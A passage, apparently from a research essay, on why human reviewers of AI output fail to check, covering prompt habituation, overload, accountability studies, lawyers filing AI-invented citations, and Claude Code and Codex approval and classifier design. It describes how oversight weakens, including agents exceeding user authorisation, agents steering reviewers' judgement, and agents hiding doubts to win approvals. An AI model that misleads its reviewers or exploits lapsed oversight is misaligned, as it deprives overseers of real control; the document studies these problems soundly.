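Reviewers may stop checking out of habit. A person who has approved fifty harmless permission prompts may approve the next one before reading it. This can happen even when she isn't bored, because she may be concentrating on her program and treat the prompt as an interruption. If habit is the cause, whether she reads a prompt should depend more on how many similar ones she has seen than on how long she has worked, and a prompt that looked different might make her stop and read.

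In Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command, the catch rate was much lower after 50 or more prompts. We would expect this from habit, but also from sensible learning. If a tester starts with no idea how often prompts are dangerous and then sees 50 safe ones in a row, a standard rule (add one to the number of dangerous prompts seen and two to the total) gives her an estimate of 1 in 52, or about 2%. She could reasonably decide to read less carefully, for the same reason that the benefits officer skips a check that isn't worth the time.

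Reviewers may stop checking out of habit or because they judge that a dangerous prompt is unlikely. An experimenter could separate these explanations by announcing after 50 prompts that one of the next five would be dangerous. A reviewer who had been weighing the odds would start reading again immediately, whereas one who had formed a habit would probably still click through some of them. Anthropic observed the decline in checking among people reviewing an AI agent, so we don't have to infer it from other fields, but the habit explanation is still a guess.

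### Too much to review

An overloaded officer has less choice about whether to check. Under Naito's condition for substantive review, the number of items multiplied by the time each needs must not exceed the time available. The officer has time to check only 28 of her 80 drafts properly, so she can either approve the other 52 in a batch or skim all 80.

When an overloaded reviewer checks one file, she loses the time to check another. Harsher penalties for mistakes won't give her more time, so at best they will make her choose more carefully which files to open. If overload is the main cause, the share of errors she catches should recover soon after the queue shrinks. It would recover more slowly if she had lost her skills, and perhaps not at all if checking still wasn't worth her effort.

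Naito also points out that an organisation sees only the errors its reviewers detect. Suppose the officer's team handles 1,000 drafts a month, 5% of them faulty, and catches 80% of the errors. The team finds 40 and misses 10. If the volume doubles and the catch rate falls to 30%, the team finds 30 and misses 70. A manager who tracks the number of errors found would see it fall by a quarter and might conclude that the AI system had improved.

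Naito's main result is that if the work of review grows by a fixed percentage each year while reviewers' capacity grows by a fixed amount, the work eventually exceeds the capacity. Suppose reviewers start with twice the time they need and the work grows by 30% a year. If capacity stays flat, they run out of time after about 2.6 years. If capacity grows each year by a tenth of its original size, they run out after about 3.9 years. If capacity stays flat but the work grows by only 15% a year, they have about five years.

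The mathematics is simple but depends on the growth continuing. Naito calls the capacity condition an uncalibrated hypothesis and limits the argument to fields such as patent examination, court filings and peer review, where anyone can submit and AI makes submissions easy to produce. A hospital that controls its own caseload may be able to keep up. The benefits agency is probably more like the hospital, because AI doesn't create more people who need housing support. It could, however, help them write longer claims and more appeals.

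Some of the best evidence that lack of time weakens review comes from patent examiners. Naito cites research on promotions that cut the hours allotted to each application. After such a promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid on average. This seems more informative than a survey because it measures the quality of decisions, but a promotion can change more than an examiner's hours, and the examiners weren't reviewing AI output. Some evidence from work with AI comes from the software company where the load per reviewer doubled, but its records don't show whether the missing reviews would have caught anything.

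### Role stress and withdrawal

The strain of conflicting or unclear demands might lead to nominal approval. The officer can't satisfy both her team leader and the auditor. She becomes tired and resentful, and eventually stops putting effort into a job she expects to get wrong whatever she does. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, she no longer has fitting intentions, even if she still has the power and knowledge to stop a faulty letter.

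Research on ordinary jobs supports part of this explanation, since it links role conflict with tension, the wish to leave and slacking. Approving a file unread is arguably a form of slacking. But a general measure of counterproductive behaviour also covers many other things, and someone who takes long lunches may still read every file she signs.

Even if each step is real, the whole chain could be weak. Suppose role conflict has a correlation of 0.3 with withdrawal, withdrawal has a correlation of 0.3 with unread approvals, and conflict is linked to unread approvals only through withdrawal. The correlation between conflict and unread approvals would then be only 0.09, so conflict would account for less than 1% of the variation in unread approvals.

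Strain can also lead people to check more, as it may have done for the NHS laboratory staff who double-checked everything and the workshop participants who graded every submission by hand. A reviewer who doesn't know what she will be blamed for may check everything, or she may stop checking because she thinks nothing she does will protect her. An average across both kinds of reviewer could show no effect of ambiguity.

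The claim that role stress causes nominal approval is an inference from other jobs, and it is weaker than the claims about overload or persuasive explanations. The experiments on people reviewing AI outputs didn't test it, because none compared reviewers who had clear, compatible instructions with reviewers who didn't. Lane and colleagues varied whether evaluators saw recommendations and rationales, Marusich and colleagues varied the explanations, and the heart-sound trial varied when doctors saw the AI's advice.

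Role conflict could also lead a reviewer to approve files without reading them, even if she feels no strain. Suppose an officer is told to read every file and to finish by five, but can't do both. Her team leader can easily see whether she has finished but not whether she has read the files, so she may calmly drop the reading. Role ambiguity can have a similar effect if she believes that "Approve" means only that she saw nothing odd and that somebody else verifies the figures.

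What an employer should do depends on why the officer stops checking. If strain makes her withdraw, a kinder manager or a rest might help. If she is simply meeting the demand that her team leader can see, and the agency looks after her wellbeing but keeps the target at eighty, she will probably be happier but still approve 52 drafts unread.

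## Does being held responsible make reviewers more careful?

The benefits agency could try to stop its officer from approving drafts without reading them by making her personally responsible for every faulty letter. In the earlier calculation, a check was worth her time only if a faulty letter was worse for her than losing 400 minutes. A formal warning on her record might well feel worse than that. She would then have her own reason to do the checks the agency already wants.

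Naming a responsible person can also help people harmed by a decision. When a claimant loses her housing support over a wrong income figure, the agency may tell her that the system drafted the letter, and the developer may tell her that an officer approved it. If one officer is named as responsible for the letter, she knows whom to ask for an explanation and a correction. Naming an officer helps less with compensation, which an agency can more easily afford. But knowing whom to ask helps the claimant even if the prospect of complaints doesn't make the officer read more files.

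### Experiments with students and pilots

In the 1990s, the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues began to test whether accountability reduces automation bias. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the kind of task they used. Eighty students tracked a moving target on a screen and watched gauges, roughly as a pilot would. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

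The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the other instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Students with the aid still did better overall than those without it, because it was right about most events.

*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports an experiment that varied what students were held accountable for. They showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Other forms of accountability didn't help, so it matters what a reviewer has to answer for. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability, cites the experiment as evidence that accountability can raise performance, but notes that most research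 has looked at people dealing with other people, not with automation.

Unlike a student in a laboratory, who has few competing demands, the benefits officer already faces role conflict. Holding her accountable for accuracy could add to it without giving her more time to check.

Professional pilots reacted differently from the students. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of modern airliners through simulated flights and varied how accountable they were. This made no significant difference to their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors.

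Pilots may already feel so responsible for a flight that an experimenter can add little to that feeling. The finding about felt accountability also came from an unplanned analysis. Conscientious pilots might both feel more accountable and check more, in which case telling other pilots they were accountable wouldn't make them more careful.

### Dividing responsibility between a doctor and a developer

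In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested what happens when doctors are supposed to share responsibility with the developer of an AI system. They recruited 105 licensed physicians in China through an online platform and excluded nine who failed attention checks. The other 96 formed four groups of 24. Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases, five easy and five difficult, adapted from Chinese medical licensing exam questions.

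For each case, the doctor gave a diagnosis and rated her confidence in it. She then saw a diagnosis and reasons from ChatGPT (GPT-5.2). If the two diagnoses differed, she could revise hers and rate her confidence again.

Before starting, doctors read a statement about how responsibility was divided between them and the AI's developer. One group had full responsibility, and another shared it equally with the developer. A third, "dynamic" group saw prompts about responsibility when the doctor and the AI disagreed. The control group saw no statement or prompts about responsibility.

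Liu and Wu measured how many final diagnoses were correct and how well the doctors were calibrated, meaning how closely their confidence matched their accuracy. If a well-calibrated doctor is 80% confident in each of 100 diagnoses, about 80 will be right. A doctor who is just as confident but right only 50 times is badly overconfident, and is unlikely to ask for a second opinion when she needs one. In the table, a smaller calibration gap is better.

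| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full clinician responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Prompts at disagreement | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Of the 240 diagnoses in each group, the doctors with full responsibility got 143 right and the control group got 142. The groups were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 8.9 percentage points worse with full responsibility to 9.8 points better. Full responsibility could therefore have a useful effect that the experiment was too small to detect. Doctors probably also assume that they are responsible for their diagnoses, so they may have learned nothing new from being told so, much as with the pilots.

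The equal-responsibility group got 119 diagnoses right. Its accuracy was 9.6 points below the control group's, a difference Liu and Wu call suggestive. A difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time if sharing responsibility had no effect (p = .07). The group's calibration was significantly worse. Liu and Wu think this may reflect diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to feel less responsible when others are responsible too, but they didn't measure how responsible anyone felt.

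The doctors who received prompts at the moment of disagreement did best, with 172 correct diagnoses. They scored 12.5 points higher than the control group (interval 4.3 to 20.7), or about one more correct diagnosis per ten cases. The prompts may have worked because they mentioned responsibility, or because they made the doctor pause and think again. To separate these explanations, Liu and Wu would have needed a fifth group that received a neutral reminder, such as "Please reconsider the evidence", at the same moment.

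Doctors may also have made more correct diagnoses without catching more of the AI's mistakes. Liu and Wu don't report how often ChatGPT was right. If it was right on, say, nine of the ten cases, doctors could have improved mainly by accepting its advice. Doctors in the equal-responsibility and dynamic groups agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than doctors in the other two groups. Yet the dynamic group's final accuracy was 22 points higher than the equal-responsibility group's.

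The calibration figures look less trustworthy than the accuracy figures. Liu and Wu converted confidence ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, coded a correct diagnosis as 1 and an incorrect one as 0, and defined calibration as the absolute difference. If they calculated this difference for each case, doctors would have to be almost certain of every right answer and have almost no confidence in their wrong ones to average 0.040. If they instead compared each doctor's average confidence with her accuracy over ten cases, luck alone would usually produce a gap of about 0.1, even for a doctor whose confidence matched her long-run accuracy. A gap as small as 0.040 would be easier to explain if overconfidence and underconfidence had cancelled out, but they can't cancel when the differences are absolute.

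The cases were also simulated. Nobody could sue the doctors, and no patient would suffer from a wrong diagnosis, so the experiment tested the effect of statements about responsibility rather than the fear of real liability. Liu and Wu also warn that doctors may get used to the prompts. Ten cases are too few to show this, but the Claude Code testers who had answered 50 permission prompts rarely stopped a dangerous command.

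The benefits agency couldn't simply copy the prompts. The software could detect a disagreement only because each doctor had already recorded her own diagnosis, whereas the officer starts from a finished draft and has made no earlier judgement to compare with it. For the prompts to work, she would first have to decide at least part of the claim herself, for instance by entering the claimant's income from the payslips before seeing the AI system's figure.

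### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, blame can fall on the human operator closest to the failure, who had little control over it, while the system and the organisations behind it escape most of the damage. The term refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to absorb force that would otherwise reach the people inside, although in Elish's version the person absorbs the harm and the technology is protected.

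The benefits officer would be in this position if her agency blamed her for an error in one of the 52 drafts that she had no time to check. She could reasonably have left those drafts unapproved if the agency would have accepted a backlog. But if it would have disciplined her for missing her target, she had little more control over the 52 letters than the claimants did.

Health research shows some of the same mismatch between responsibility and influence. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, 27 of which discussed the ethics of accountability. Thirteen papers argued that the clinician remains responsible. Two pointed out that influence over decisions was spreading to vendors, developers, and workflow designers. For example, a radiologist may be responsible for every scan she reads, even though a vendor's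 software determines which scans she sees first and how suspicious a finding must be to trigger an alert.

These numbers are counts of what researchers wrote, so they don't measure anyone's influence. Strong and colleagues say that studies often discussed accountability but rarely evaluated it empirically. We therefore can't tell from the two papers whether vendors have gained influence in a few hospitals or in most. The papers do show why it isn't enough to repeat that the doctor decides.

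Blaming the reviewer can also leave the cause of the errors in place. Checking the officer's other 52 drafts properly would take 780 minutes of staff time a day. If 1% are wrong and the agency's loss from each faulty letter is equivalent to 6,000 minutes, it loses an average of 3,120 minutes a day by leaving them unread, so it should hire more people. But if it could pass 80% of that loss on to someone else, its own share would be 624 minutes, and it would lose less by leaving the drafts unread. A public agency probably can't pass on that much, but a private company might if its contracts or customers put most of the blame on the person who signed.

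### Lawyers who file invented cases

Courts provide a good test of when it is fair to blame the person who signed. Language models sometimes invent legal cases, with names and citations, and lawyers have included them in filings they signed. Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was only alleged.

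The database listed about 712 cases at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 on 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. The total tripled in less than ten months, although Charlotin may have added some older decisions in that time.

Most of these entries don't involve a punished lawyer. Of the 1,492 American entries, 885 involved people who represented themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Vaquill found that the database recorded a professional sanction in 116 of those 587. In a separate count of 284 Canadian decisions, 23% led to a severe sanction, 42% to a warning, and 35% to no recorded sanction, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026).

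American entries in the database involving lawyers rose from about 17 a month in 2025 to about 39 a month in 2026, despite well-publicised punishments. The rise could mean that blame doesn't make lawyers more careful, but lawyers may also be using AI more, and courts may be better at spotting invented cases. If lawyers filed four times as many AI-assisted briefs a month in 2026 and courts caught the same share of the bad ones, each brief would be only a little over half as likely to contain an invented case as in 2025. Without a count of all AI-assisted filings, the database can't show whether sanctions deter anyone.

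One court case gives better evidence on whether a reviewer deserved blame than on whether blame makes reviewers more careful. *Lawyer barred from European court over 'numerous' errors in submissions* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing people before it for two years. Her submissions cited cases that didn't exist, invented paragraphs in real judgments, and relied on real cases that contradicted her argument. The judges said that a "cursory" check of the court's own database would easily have revealed many of the errors.

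National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark dispute in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief did not exist. The defendant's lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. After the judge warned him, he submitted another invented case. The judge held that even if the lawyer's account were true, he would have broken the rules by submitting cases he had not read.

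These lawyers weren't in a moral crumple zone, because they could look up each case, had the training to understand it, and could delete anything they couldn't find. A lawyer may be short of time, but she usually has more say over what she files than the benefits officer has over her queue. *Human in the Loop Is Not Enough to Ensure Success*, on the blog eDiscovery Today, suggests that the human had become a "scapegoat in the loop" in all 1,812 cases then in the database. That goes too far, because someone who signs a brief without looking up its citations has skipped a check she was responsible for making.

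The developer may still share responsibility. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that specialised legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. A lawyer who pays for such a tool could reasonably expect better, but she can still check the output herself, so both can be at fault. In one federal appeal, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool sold to lawyers. According to Vaquill, the court said that the risk of errors remained even with tools from trusted providers.

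Fault is harder to assign when several people handle a document. In a Delaware case, a judge found three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute, though he took responsibility for its errors. The ruling shows that a court can hold someone responsible and still consider his lack of time when deciding on a penalty.

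A signatory shouldn't escape blame by voluntarily giving up control. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* reports another New York case, in which a lawyer let other people use his login to file papers he had not written, reviewed or authorised. The court treated his duty to check as one he couldn't delegate. He could have kept control of his login, whereas the benefits officer didn't choose to receive eighty drafts a day.

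Judges can also be removed from cases over AI errors in documents that others drafted for them. A federal appeals court removed a Mississippi judge from a lawsuit in October 2026 after a law clerk used AI to draft one of his orders, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). The order included an invented citation and statements attributed to people who did not exist. Removing the judge makes sense even if the clerk was mainly to blame, because the parties need to trust that a judge has considered their case. The aim was to protect the proceedings, whether or not removal would make other judges more careful.

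Sometimes the person who suffers most had no part in the review. In the trademark case, the judge made the lawyer pay $38,877.59 in costs and also ended the lawsuit by ruling against the lawyer's client. The client had presumably hired a lawyer because it couldn't check legal arguments itself.

### Attention and blame

The officer can be responsible for a letter in the sense that she knows, before approving it, what she must check, and also in the sense that she takes the blame if it is wrong. She learns where to look from an instruction to compare the income figure with the payslips, but not from a contract clause that makes her liable for all errors.

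Liability can also direct reviewers' attention, but mainly towards faults that other people are likely to notice. Suppose a lawyer needs one minute to confirm that a cited case exists and half an hour to read it. At $300 an hour, confirming that all 60 cases in a brief exist costs $300, and reading them costs $9,000. If 10% of AI-assisted briefs contain an invented case and courts notice half of those, a lawyer who files a brief unchecked has a 5% chance of being caught with an invented case.

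Among the American lawyers in Charlotin's database, about 27% had to pay money, with a median of $3,000, and about 20% received a professional sanction. If a sanction costs a lawyer another $50,000 in lost work, her expected loss from filing unchecked is

0.05 × (0.27 × $3,000 + 0.20 × $50,000) ≈ $540.

The threat of punishment gives a lawyer enough reason to check quickly that the cases exist, but not nearly enough to read every one. That threat alone would therefore lead her to remove invented cases but leave in real ones that don't support her argument. Her duty to her client and her wish to win give her better reasons to read the cases.

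Directed responsibility will probably cause the officer less strain, provided she can do the required checks. It reduces role ambiguity because she knows what "Approve" means. If comparing the income figure with the payslips takes three minutes, she can do it for all eighty drafts in four hours, whereas verifying everything would still take twenty. In Liu and Wu's study, doctors reported a lower mental load when they received prompts at disagreement, but so did the doctors who shared responsibility equally and performed worst, so a lighter load doesn't always mean better review.

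Holding a reviewer liable for faults she can't detect may make her anxious, like the NHS doctors who were unsure how much blame they would bear, without making her more accurate. It could also lead her to refuse too many claims. If fear of blame makes a wrong approval feel 99 times as bad as a needless refusal, instead of nine times, she will start refusing claims at a 1% chance of error instead of 10%, and many claimants will wait for money they are owed. These effects are inferred, since neither the experiments nor the court records measured anxiety about liability.

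Fear of blame can also discourage people from admitting mistakes, and some American courts have tried to counter this. In a 2026 case, an appeals court admonished a lawyer but imposed no further sanction, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026). At the hearing, he had denied using AI, but he later wrote to the court to apologise and admit that he had copied two non-existent cases from another brief. The judges also took into account that the errors were unintentional and supported a point nobody disputed. Another appeals court told a lawyer that it would probably have punished her less if she had been more forthcoming, according to Vaquill. If the benefits officer could expect similar treatment, she would have good reason to report a faulty letter as soon as she noticed it, perhaps before the claimant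 missed a rent payment.

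## What changes when the developer sets the reviewer's role?

The benefits officer's agency hired her, set her target of eighty drafts and decides what happens when she refuses one. Suppose she leaves to run a small business and uses an AI agent to handle its accounts. Nobody gives her a job description for approving the agent's actions. When the agent stops to ask for permission, it offers her a few answers, and most of what she knows about choosing between them comes from the company that built the agent.

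Developers also write rules for people who judge AI output for a living. A developer can hire a contractor to score its model's answers. The contractor employs the raters, but they follow the developer's guidelines.

### Three arrangements

The table compares typical versions of the three arrangements. It is a generalisation, and individual contracts and products differ.

| | Employer defines the job | Developer defines it through a product | Developer writes rules for a contractor's raters |
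|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Employer | Developer's defaults, which users or employers may change | Developer |
| Standard | Employer or profession | Often only a general instruction to check | Developer's guidelines |
| Pace | Employer's targets | The agent's speed and the user's deadlines | Time limits from the developer or contractor |
| Pay | Employer | Nothing extra for reviewing | Contractor, from the developer's fee |
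| Who sees the work | Managers and auditors | Developer, across many users; employer, if it keeps logs | Contractor and developer |
| Can the reviewer negotiate? | With her manager | Mostly by changing settings | With the contractor, which may not control the rules |
| Who bears the error? | The person affected, the employer and often the reviewer | Mostly the user and her employer | People who use the model; the rater may lose work |

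Many jobs combine the first two arrangements. A programmer who uses a coding agent at work has a manager and deadlines, but the agent's developer decides what a permission prompt looks like. Someone who uses the same agent at home may have no instructions except the developer's.

Unlike the other reviewers, raters usually aren't signing off on an answer when they score it. A low score may influence a later version of the model, but it doesn't stop the answer from reaching anyone. Raters are still worth comparing with the other reviewers because they show what happens when the developer writes nearly all the rules.

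An employer may define the reviewer's role no better than a developer would. Cigna set its doctors' role, and they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial.

### How a product sets a role

Claude Code is a useful example because Anthropic documents its approval prompts in detail. According to Anthropic, in manual mode the software requires approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and always for commands longer than 10,000 characters, because they are too long for it to analyse. Reading 10,000 characters of plain English takes about seven minutes at an ordinary speed, and a dense command would take much longer. The reviewer therefore has to assess some of the commands that are hardest to read.

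A typical approval prompt shows a short description, such as "Run the test suite", above the command. This helps a user who can't read the command, but it also lets her approve the action without reading the command. In Claude Code's "auto mode", an AI classifier checks actions in place of the user. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic removes the agent's messages and its descriptions of its actions before the classifier sees them, so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. A human reviewer still sees the agent's descriptions and can be misled by them.

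The sample prompt in Anthropic's documentation offers four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for this kind of command; yes, and switch to auto mode; and no. Three of the four let the command run, and two of those also reduce later prompts. "Don't ask again" is a bigger decision than it looks, because the saved rule applies to future sessions anywhere in the same code repository.

Refusing takes slightly more effort than approving. If the user only answers no, the agent usually stops working. If she wants it to continue, she has to add a comment, which the agent receives as the reason for her refusal. The comment can be a few words long, and the agent needs some explanation to do better. Still, the user faces a smaller version of the benefits officer's problem of having to justify refusals.

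A keyboard shortcut can change what a reviewer approves. In Claude Code, Shift+Tab normally switches between permission modes, but when a plan is awaiting approval, it approves the plan. In versions before 2.1.235, pressing Shift+Tab while commenting on a file change discarded the comment and approved that kind of action for the rest of the session, so a user could have given this broad approval by accident while typing an objection.

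Where auto mode is available, the first option on the plan menu approves the plan and starts auto mode. The plan may then be the last thing the user reviews before the work is finished. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 programmers who used coding agents. Several treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. But even a user who reviews the plan carefully before approving it won't catch the agent departing from it later.

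Product instructions often give users only general guidance on what to verify. Anthropic's documentation says to use auto mode where the user trusts the "general direction" of the task, but not as a replacement for review on sensitive operations. That is sensible advice for someone who knows which operations are sensitive, but the former benefits officer might not realise that a routine-looking change to her accounts folder would also change the copy her accountant uses.

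Instructions that the reviewer never sees can influence her too. In Anthropic's experiment, 50 analysts didn't know that the researchers had told each agent which options to argue for. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that analysts switched 60% of the time when an agent argued against the option they had already said they preferred, and 6% of the time when it agreed with them. In a questionnaire afterwards, 52% of respondents said that the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

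The experiment shows that the person who configures an agent can influence a reviewer without giving her an order. An employer could also do this if it wrote the agent's instructions. The researchers wrote the instructions used in the experiment, so the result doesn't show that any developer steers users this way in its products.

The product is only one influence on how carefully people review. Dhanorkar and colleagues spoke to one programmer who read and approved every line because his coworkers would rely on him to know exactly how the code worked. Another let an agent "run wild" on prototypes whose design didn't matter much. The first programmer's reason for checking came from his workplace, so he would probably have continued even if the product had stopped prompting him to.

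### Claude Code's defaults in 2026

Anthropic substantially changed the Claude Code user's job during 2026. In March, Claude Code still asked by default for approval of every file change and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called this default "purposefully conservative" and introduced automated approval as a research preview for the company's Team plan. An administrator had to approve the feature before anyone could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026).

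Anthropic was fairly cautious about the new mode at first. It tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and the classifier let about nine of them (17%) through. With so few actions tested, the long-run rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic said the change would be a big improvement for people who had turned off permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approved every action.

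On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Users who had chosen another default might see a one-time prompt asking whether to switch. Defaults fixed by an administrator stayed the same. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through cloud providers still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to change their default within about a month.

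The August change applied to both careful and careless users. Suppose one user in ten reads every prompt and catches 95% of dangerous commands, while the other nine catch 5%. The average catch rate across all ten is 14%, close to what Anthropic found among its testers. A classifier that catches 89% makes the group much safer on average, which can justify the new default, but it makes the careful user slightly less safe unless she switches back.

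Many users had already changed the role themselves. Nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Anthropic also says that 5% had allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as allowing any Python code. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. In the first case, almost everyone who wrote a rule had effectively allowed any command. In the second, about a quarter of all active users had.

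A programmer might add a rule that lets Claude Code run any Python command without her approval, so that her tests aren't interrupted. But a Python program can also delete files or send them elsewhere, so she may believe that she still approves risky actions when she has exempted most of them. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores these broad rules so that the classifier can check the commands, and restores them when the user leaves that mode. Claude Code's developer has overruled the user's earlier decision, probably to her benefit.

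In an update on 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans the following week. It had tested the mode internally and with outside specialists, and said it had used the findings to strengthen it across its products. But it said the data it published came from Claude Code. People who use an agent for email or spreadsheets may face different risks than programmers do, so the coding results are weaker evidence for them.

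By late November, interactive terminal sessions started in auto mode by default on every plan and provider if the user had a recent version of Claude Code. But for organisations using Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, sessions started in manual mode unless someone chose otherwise. Anthropic can also turn auto mode off from its own servers, so that new sessions start in manual mode. A user might therefore have to approve individual actions again even though neither she nor her employer had changed anything.

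Auto mode doesn't remove the reviewer completely. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In Anthropic's March test on 10,000 actions from its employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If these mistakes were independent, three in a row would be extremely rare, so a prompt after three blocks should be a better sign of danger than a routine prompt. But the mistakes may not be independent, because a classifier that doesn't recognise a company's own storage system may block the same harmless upload repeatedly.

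The user who receives one of these prompts has also seen less of what led up to it, and may have been away for an hour while the agent worked. Bainbridge worried about a similar job in industrial plants.

### What employers can change

An employer can set Claude Code's starting mode for everyone, but a programmer can still change modes during a session unless an administrator has disabled the one she wants. Administrators can disable both auto mode and the mode that skips permission checks, and users can't override those settings. Administrators can also write rules that force a prompt for particular actions, even in auto mode. A company can therefore still require a human reviewer to approve every release of its software.

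*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how three companies use these powers. Anthropic published the article to promote auto mode, so it is better evidence of what customers can do with auto mode than of how well auto mode works. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Its platform engineering manager set his own agent to ask him before messaging other people. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, an engineer uses auto mode for his own code but reviews each of the agent's comments on colleagues' code before it is sent.

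Before auto mode existed, the Nuro engineer had started building his own version. It used a small AI model to approve routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person. An employer with skilled programmers can redesign the reviewer's role itself, but the benefits agency would probably need help.

A third engineer, at the payroll company Gusto, switches from auto mode to a mode called "accept edits" when he works on production systems, and says he checks each action by hand. "Ultimately, you’re still responsible for what happens," he told Vorwerck. But according to Anthropic's documentation, "accept edits" approves file changes and common commands for moving or deleting files in the working folder without asking. Unless he has added stricter rules, he can check some of those actions only after they have happened. If an experienced engineer's description of his review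 doesn't quite match the product's settings, less experienced users are likely to have more trouble.

OpenAI makes a similar division in its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users can't override, from managed defaults, which users can change during a session but which are restored the next time Codex starts. An administrator can set an approval policy as either a requirement or a default.

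Codex also has an automated reviewer. OpenAI writes its default policy, an enterprise can replace part of that policy, and individual users can write their own, which ranks below the enterprise's. If the automated reviewer blocks an action, the user can approve one retry of that exact action. According to OpenAI, the retry goes back to the automated reviewer, which can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of refusal. The user's approval is then evidence for the automated reviewer's decision. This may be a good safeguard against a tired programmer, but it gives the automated reviewer the final decision, which people usually expect a human to make.

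In its own offices, OpenAI supplements employees' approvals with the automated reviewer and requires Codex to work inside a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach. A small customer can copy those settings, but it has to know that they exist and understand what they do.

### Users without the means to check

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers, deployers and users ought to share oversight, but that in practice nearly all of it falls on users. They point out that guidelines and on-screen messages tell users to "review" claims and "double-check" for mistakes, while the tools they would need to do so effectively are "virtually absent".

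They start with the user, who wants to finish her own task but also has to judge whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe, and foresee its consequences. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them. Controls that show her what the agent is doing don't necessarily help her understand whether it should be doing it.

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument about lost practice to AI agents, and conclude that the reviewer's job gradually makes the user worse at it. They call on developers to build products that support people's attention and on deployers to provide training, rest and suitable incentives. If either does nothing, the user can't easily make up for it by trying harder.

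"Virtually absent" seems too strong a description of control, since Claude Code users can forbid commands, require prompts, edit plans and attach comments to their decisions. It is more plausible for understanding, because a rule that blocks a dangerous command doesn't help someone who doesn't know the command is dangerous.

Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews support parts of this argument. Several of the programmers felt they had little control over how an agent worked. One kept the default settings and had hardly looked at the alternatives, and another used an agent that a different team had set up, without knowing which model it ran on. But others spent a lot of time configuring their agents. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025, before many of the current controls existed.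 Passi co-wrote both papers, so they aren't fully independent.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Suppose one version of an agent explains its doubts and users approve 90% of its actions, while another hides its doubts and users approve 97%. A developer that treats approvals as a sign of quality would choose the second version, and the hidden doubts would make careful review harder. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and don't show that it has happened at any company. The loop would occur only if the developer used approvals to select or train its systems, and a developer could avoid it by checking approvals against an independent measure of quality.

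Developers' best reply is that they can measure review on a scale few employers can match. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It says its public API, which other companies use to build on its models, gives it broad visibility across thousands of customers. Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command had a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. If a company ran the same test once on each of 30 reviewers, the margin would be about 12 points.

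Developers can also fix a problem for everyone at once. If Anthropic finds that users misread a prompt, it can rewrite it in the next version. Otherwise, thousands of employers would each have to notice the problem and train their staff to avoid it. But a bad redesign spreads just as fast, as happened with the shortcut that turned a comment into an approval.

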